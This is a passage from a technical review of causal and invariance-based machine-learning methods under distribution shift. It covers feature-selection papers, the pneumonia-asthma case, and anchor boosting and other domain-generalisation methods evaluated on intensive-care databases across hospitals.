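CAFE had the best score in every new domain, and its score in the training domain was little or no worse. If the result holds up, it is a substantial gain under natural shifts. But the model with raw features was XGBoost, a tree-based method, at default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned at least a dozen methods on the full feature set. Some of the raw-feature scores elsewhere in the paper also look too low. On one wine-quality dataset, the raw features score 0.377, while randomly transformed features score 0.599 in a comparison that should follow the same protocol.

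It is also unclear how much the causal graph contributed under these shifts. In a separate test, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the causal groups with random groups of the same size. Compared with random grouping, causal grouping improved performance by 5 to 12 per cent and grouping by correlation by 2 to 6 per cent. This is good evidence that the graph carries useful information, but they do not report the same comparison for the census shifts. They also usually left the original features in their own units, and the arrows that NOTEARS finds can depend on units. In any case, CAFE keeps non-causal features, so its success would not support discarding them.

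*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that keeps a fixed number of the original features. It looks for subsets with a low average loss and a low variance of the loss across environments, and uses ICP to make probable causes more likely to enter the search. On 12 datasets, it beat seven other feature selection methods, including ICP alone.

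Every method in that comparison had to select the same number of features, and the researchers then fitted a simple linear or logistic model to them. The main results do not include a model with all the features, which could matter. On the Ionosphere dataset, the competing selection methods scored between 0.81 and 0.85, while XGBoost on the raw features scored 0.91 in the CAFE experiments, though the two protocols differ. The researchers also constructed the environments themselves by dividing the data or transforming groups of features. When they removed the ICP guidance, the method remained competitive, so most of its advantage may come from the search procedure.

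Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, try to identify the causal features of an already trained model. They replace each feature's values with values from a reference environment and measure how much the predictions change. If the size of this change varies between environments, they treat the feature as spurious. On bicycle-hire data, 75 per cent of the seven features ranked most causal were causes according to domain knowledge. But eight of the 12 features were causes, so a random choice would have scored 67 per cent on average. On wine data, the best score was 57 per cent, against 55 per cent for a random choice.

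They did not test whether removing the suspected features improves accuracy in a new domain. Their method also assumes that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment, and this assumption fails for age when a hospital model is applied to Medicare patients.

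## Hospital data: prediction across sites and clinical case reports

Hospital records describe patients under the care they received, so a model trained on them learns the staff's habits along with the course of the disease. In several published cases, people who knew those habits could explain a fault that didn't show up in the accuracy figures. It is a separate question whether causal methods also predict better at a new hospital, and the largest studies of it use intensive care records.

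### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Good predictions could help doctors decide whom to admit. Pneumonia caught outside hospital affects more than three million Americans a year and leads to over a million admissions, according to slides from Brunel University (2018). Rich Caruana, a co-author, recalled in a 2017 talk that neural networks were the most accurate. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because another method, which produces readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

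The association was real, because the hospital often sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and these patients tended to seek help sooner. Caruana suspects that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but nobody could interpret the network well enough to check.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die under this care, that 20 per cent would die at home, and that 10 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on the records gives asthma patients a risk of 5 per cent, which is correct as long as their care stays the same. If doctors use the prediction to send them home, the risk becomes 20 per cent. The doctors need P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is hard to estimate from the records because few asthma patients stayed at home. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care needs the 5 per cent. Caruana (2022) draws the same distinction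 in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the model is right for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia with models that people can read and edit. Their generalised additive models add up a separate curve for each feature, so a doctor can look at the curve for asthma and change it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, these models also showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease appeared to lower the risk, a pattern the rule-learning method had missed. Caruana advises being especially suspicious of jumps in risk at round numbers, since they almost always come from human decisions or policies.

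Knowing the admission policy made it clear why the association held in the records and why using it to decide admissions was dangerous. The model was corrected by hand, without a causal algorithm to choose the edit. An edited model would score worse on the old records, where asthma patients did die less often, so showing that the edit improved predictions would require data from patients treated under a different policy. The case supports using readable models and local knowledge, but it does not show whether a causal method would have predicted better.

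### Skin markings, monitors and hospital beds

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it. Networks that detect melanoma can learn to rely on these markings, or on rulers in the picture, and then fail at clinics that use them differently. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) explain this with a causal graph in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. The disease affects the skin's appearance, which affects both the photograph and the doctor's decision to mark the skin. The clinic also affects the markings, so their association with the disease can vary between clinics. They suggest digitally removing the markings or training for invariance across clinics, but do not compare the accuracy of either remedy with that of ordinary training.

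Equipment can cause a similar failure. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the hospitals' monitors produce different data for the same patient. Investigators first try reweighting the training records, which does not help. If the new monitor reads blood pressure 5 units too high, for example, subtracting 5 corrects the readings, but no reweighting of patients does. Butler and colleagues add that software updates have affected the performance of medical imaging systems in real hospitals. Record systems also change. COVID-19 had no ICD-10 diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

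*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* examined models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models were trained on records from many institutions and did very well on separate data from many institutions, but they did much worse at a single new site. The likely explanation, according to the evaluation, is that a child's future place of care depends on free beds, nursing capacity, doctors' training and local protocols as well as on the illness. That would be a change in the target's own mechanism, and a predictor built on the target's causal parents has no protection against such a change. New models trained at the site with the same method and the same types of data performed excellently, so local data solved the problem without a causal method.

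### Nine intensive-care databases

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) tested a causally motivated method on about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases on three continents.

| Database | Source | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 hospitals across the United States | 188,257 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 |
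| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 |
| MIMIC-III | The same Boston hospital, 2001–2008 | 27,337 |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 |
| PICdb | A children's hospital in China | 12,565 |
| Zigong | Patients with suspected infections, China | 2,583 |

The researchers held back PICdb, Zigong and NWICU from training because they expected these databases to differ most from the others. PICdb covers children, Zigong covers only patients with a suspected infection, and NWICU has sparser measurements. The researchers tested on these three after training on all six core databases, and on each core database after training on the other five. The two Boston databases differ partly because the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

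The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours later and the logarithm of blood creatinine 24 hours later. High lactate is one sign of circulatory failure, and high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. The models used 100 to 200 features that summarise each patient's recent measurements and treatments. Circulatory failure followed in 17.8 per cent of the eICU samples but 1.2 per cent of the PICdb samples.

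Londschien and colleagues expect causal relations, such as the effect of vasopressor drugs on blood pressure, to be the same in every hospital. Patients given vasopressors also die more often, because doctors give the drugs to the sickest patients, and this association can change with treatment policy. Anchor regression, which penalises average errors that differ between environments, should make a model rely less on associations that change in this way.

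### How anchor boosting works

Anchor regression is linear, while predictors of events in intensive care often use *boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees. Londschien and colleagues combined the two in *anchor boosting*. With the database as the anchor, it works as follows:

1. Predict the average outcome for every record.
2. Compute each record's residual, and add γ − 1 times the average residual in its database.
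3. Fit a small decision tree to the resulting numbers. The tree sorts records into groups, called leaves.
4. Choose the leaf values that minimise the anchor regression objective for these groups.
5. Add a tenth of each leaf value to the predictions for its records, then return to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

Suppose a record has a residual of 0.2 and the average residual in its database is 0.1. Ordinary boosting, with γ = 1, fits the next tree to 0.2. With γ = 5, the target becomes 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, which gives more weight to errors shared across a database. Step 4 matters because a simpler way of setting the leaf values failed to converge when γ was 50 or more, even with very small step sizes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and adjusts the residuals to match.

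Anchor regression's worst-case guarantee does not carry over to trees. Londschien and colleagues rely on the intuition that making residuals more similar across hospitals should still help. They also note that a tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of its training data, so its predictions for unusual patients stay within the range of observed values.

### The size of the gains

The table shows the reported improvements when γ is above 1, compared with the same method at γ = 1. For kidney injury, the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more of the events with fewer false alarms.

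| Task | Method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Boosting | Squared error about 1% lower for eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and about 3% lower for PICdb |
| Creatinine | Linear | Squared error about 1–3% lower for SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, with smaller gains for eICU and MIMIC-III |
| Kidney injury | Boosting | Area about 1% higher for some databases and about 4% higher for PICdb |
| Lactate | Linear | Lower squared error for SICdb, NWICU and PICdb |
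| Lactate | Boosting | Similar to the linear results, but noisier |
| Circulatory failure | Boosting | Better for some databases, often those held back as most dissimilar |

Londschien and colleagues tested whether a gain of 1 per cent matters by training new models on increasing numbers of patients from the target database alone, and finding how many patients such a model needed to match the one trained elsewhere. For creatinine, the best γ roughly doubled this number for MIMIC-III with boosting, and for eICU, SICdb and Zigong with linear models. Error falls slowly as records accumulate, so a 1 per cent gain can equal the improvement from doubling a local dataset.

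On the same scale, the improvement for PICdb was relatively small, although its percentage gain with boosting was the largest. Training on data from fewer than 100 local children was enough to match the models trained elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the method helps most in the databases furthest from the training data. This fits the percentage gains with boosting, but PICdb, the most dissimilar database, gained little when measured by how many local patients' data the method saved.

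The results also contradict anchor regression's assumption that, apart from the shift, prediction is equally difficult everywhere. Under that assumption, the largest errors should occur where the shift is largest. In these data, errors differed between databases by far more than any change in γ could explain, and the databases with the largest errors were not necessarily those with the largest shifts.

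### Choosing γ and the anchor

The table shows the gains at a good γ, which the researchers could identify because they had outcomes from the target database. A hospital without such outcomes has to choose γ another way. Londschien and colleagues tried leaving out one core database at a time and picking the γ with the lowest average error on the databases left out. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. The hospitals with the most to gain would therefore have missed part of the benefit.

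Choosing γ by the result on the worst database instead of the average would fit the theory better, but the worst result may come from the database where prediction is hardest, regardless of the shift. Setting γ from knowledge of the size of the shift is also problematic, because the best γ does not depend only on that size. In the linear models, increasing the ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten.

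The theory also requires the anchor to be *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the system affects it. A database label plausibly qualifies, but a diagnosis code does not, because staff usually assign it at the end of a stay and it depends on how the illness developed. Londschien and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption by using diagnosis codes as anchors, and a γ above 1 still improved lactate predictions for some databases. Anchors that combined the database with admission type, insurance, ward and year also improved predictions, as did even anchors that gave every patient a separate label.

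They take this as a sign that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which is useful for hospitals without a clean anchor. The result also weakens the causal explanation of the gains. With patient labels as anchors, the method penalizes errors that persist throughout a patient's stay, and reducing such errors might help at a new hospital whether or not the model relies more on causes. An experiment with random groups as anchors could help distinguish between the two explanations.

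### Three regimes of local data

A few local records can change which method is best. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes according to how many patients from the new hospital have known outcomes:

- **Very few local patients.** The best choice is a model trained entirely on external data.
- **A moderate number.** The best choice is an external model refitted to the local patients.
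- **Many local patients.** The best choice is a model trained only on local data, and the external data add nothing.

Refitting a linear model means minimising the error on local patients plus a penalty α‖b − b_source‖², which keeps the coefficients b close to those of the external model. Refitting boosted trees means keeping each tree's structure and moving its leaf values towards those that fit the local patients. If a leaf's old value is 0.10, the value that fits the local patients is 0.30 and the old value has a weight of 0.6, the new value is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. Cross-validation on the local patients selects both the weight and γ, so γ no longer has to be chosen without outcomes.

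For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once data from 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The researchers extended their curves beyond the number of patients in each database, so some of the higher figures may be extrapolations. For lactate and creatinine in PICdb, all the external data combined were only as useful as data from about 100 local children. These figures measure the benefit of the external records and the model as a whole, and most of that benefit would remain without the anchor penalty.

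The middle regime resembles the light-tunnel experiments by Kostin and colleagues, in which a few labelled records replaced much of the causal knowledge. The anchor penalty matters most before a hospital has collected enough of its own outcome data, for example when it opens a new unit.

### Other training methods and larger datasets

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, found that special training methods helped little in intensive care prediction. They used four of the same databases (AUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV), with 334,812 stays before exclusions, to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. When they moved a model to another database, its AUC sometimes fell by about 0.2.

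The preprint of the study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), compares ERM with risk extrapolation and four other methods. CORAL aligns the correlations between learned features across hospitals, and Fishr aligns the variances of training gradients. MLDG simulates shifts during training, and GroupDRO concentrates on the hospital with the largest error. Each model was trained on three databases and tested on the fourth. The table shows the AUC averaged over the four test databases.

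| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CORAL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Fishr | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| MLDG | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GroupDRO | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Risk extrapolation produced the largest single gain, raising the AUC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754. But on the same task, it lowered the AUC from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU and from 0.835 to 0.746 in MIMIC-IV. A hospital could not have known in advance whether the method would raise or lower its AUC. GroupDRO was significantly better than ERM in 2 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

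Training on several databases helped more than any of these methods. A model trained on three databases did about as well in the fourth as the best model trained on a single database, so a hospital did not need to know which of the other hospitals it most resembled. However, these pooled models often overestimated risk and needed recalibration. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that good performance still depended on having a compatible hospital in the training data.

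One of their examples shows how the shift gap can mislead. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it appeared to transfer with no loss. But sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, where a locally trained model reached 0.824. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough records.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rockenschaub and colleagues did not include anchor regression among their five methods, and they had three training databases where Londschien and colleagues had five or six. With so few environments and so many features, Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems give little reason to expect invariance methods to succeed. The anchor penalty is also a milder constraint. Gains of 1 to 4 per cent at a favourable γ are small enough to be hidden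 by variation between training runs. Londschien and colleagues provide evidence of a modest benefit from one method, but the results of Rockenschaub and colleagues are evidence that a hospital should not expect such a benefit from methods of this kind in general.

Burger and colleagues (2025) rely on scale instead. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, they train ICareFM on 650,000 stays and more than a billion measurements from the United States, Europe and China. The model learns by predicting when events in a patient's record will occur, so it needs no separate labels for each task. They report that it consistently outperformed conventional models, including in hospitals absent from its training data.

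Londschien and colleagues summarise its scaling law as follows: quadrupling the external data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data. If records from 100,000 outside patients were worth 4,000 local ones, records from 400,000 would be worth about 8,000. ICareFM's performance at new hospitals was worth several thousand local patients, similar to what Londschien and colleagues found for boosted trees on most of the core databases. This rough comparison shows no decisive advantage for either the causal penalty or the larger model. Pre-training also seems to help most where local records are scarce. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), a smaller pre-trained model predicted death better than models trained from scratch, particularly with fewer than 5,000 local examples.

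### A procedure for anticipating shifts

Butler and colleagues' 2026 framework is guidance for people who design clinical models. It recommends four stages:

1. Define the target, the available inputs and the environments in which the model will operate.
2. Draw a causal graph that includes the expected shifts.
3. Check whether enough stable information remains for a useful prediction, and whether the hospital can afford to update the model.
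4. Choose a strategy, such as dropping unstable features, reweighting the records or adapting the model after deployment.

In one example from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and whether the patient takes the drug donepezil. Some clinics prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, and others at the first signs. A model trained at a clinic that prescribes late would raise false alarms at one that prescribes early. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend using only the marker, which in their graph is a stable feature but not a cause of dementia. They add that a designer could keep the drug as a feature if stress tests suggest that the loss of accuracy would be small, or reweight the records if data from the new clinic are available.

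In another example, asthma again appears protective, this time because of how patients are selected. The model predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital, and a specialist hospital admits people for either severe heart failure or severe asthma. In an invented population of 1,000 people with heart failure, 200 have severe heart failure, and a tenth of both the severe and the mild cases have asthma. If the hospital admits all the severe cases, half of the mild cases with asthma and a tenth of the other mild cases, then 33 per cent of the admitted patients with asthma have severe heart failure, compared with 71 per cent of those without asthma.

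Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient by 1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure). A mild case then counts twice if the patient has asthma and ten times if not, so the share of severe cases becomes 20 per cent in both groups and the false link disappears. They acknowledge that this requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

The weighting also has a limit that they do not discuss. It describes everybody with heart failure, but hospitals will use the model only for admitted patients. Suppose a community hospital admits all the severe cases, 80 per cent of the mild cases with asthma and 40 per cent of the other mild cases. Among its admitted patients, heart failure is then severe in 24 per cent of those with asthma and 38 per cent of the rest. The weighted model's 20 per cent is closer to both figures than the original 33 and 71 per cent, but it is still too low. To predict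 correctly, the hospital would need to account for its own admission policy.

Butler and colleagues do not test the framework by comparing models built with and without it. They concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that staff routines and institutional targets may be hard to describe formally. The framework is valuable because it makes designers ask, before a model fails, which habits and instruments will differ.

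### Models in clinical use

None of the studies above tests whether a causal method improves predictions or patients' outcomes in everyday care. Londschien and colleagues used historical records, and they believe theirs is the first application of anchor regression to medical prediction. Bedside evidence is scarce for other models too. According to *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility safety or effectiveness*, researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for intensive-care decisions, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials.

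*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes Pacmed Critical, a model that staff at three Dutch hospitals use to help judge whether a patient can safely leave intensive care. Each hospital has a version trained on its own records, because such models often perform badly at other hospitals. Building each version is slow and expensive, and a hospital with few records may not be able to do it.

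Retraining also improved the ELDER-ICU model, which predicts death among older patients in intensive care, in the places where it had performed worst. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model* reports an AUC of 0.804 to 0.864 in American and Austrian groups, but 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Retraining on local records raised the AUC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China. A causal method would be most valuable to hospitals that cannot retrain, so a trial should include them. The trial would also have to allow for the problem in the pneumonia case, since doctors who act on a prediction change the outcomes used to judge it.
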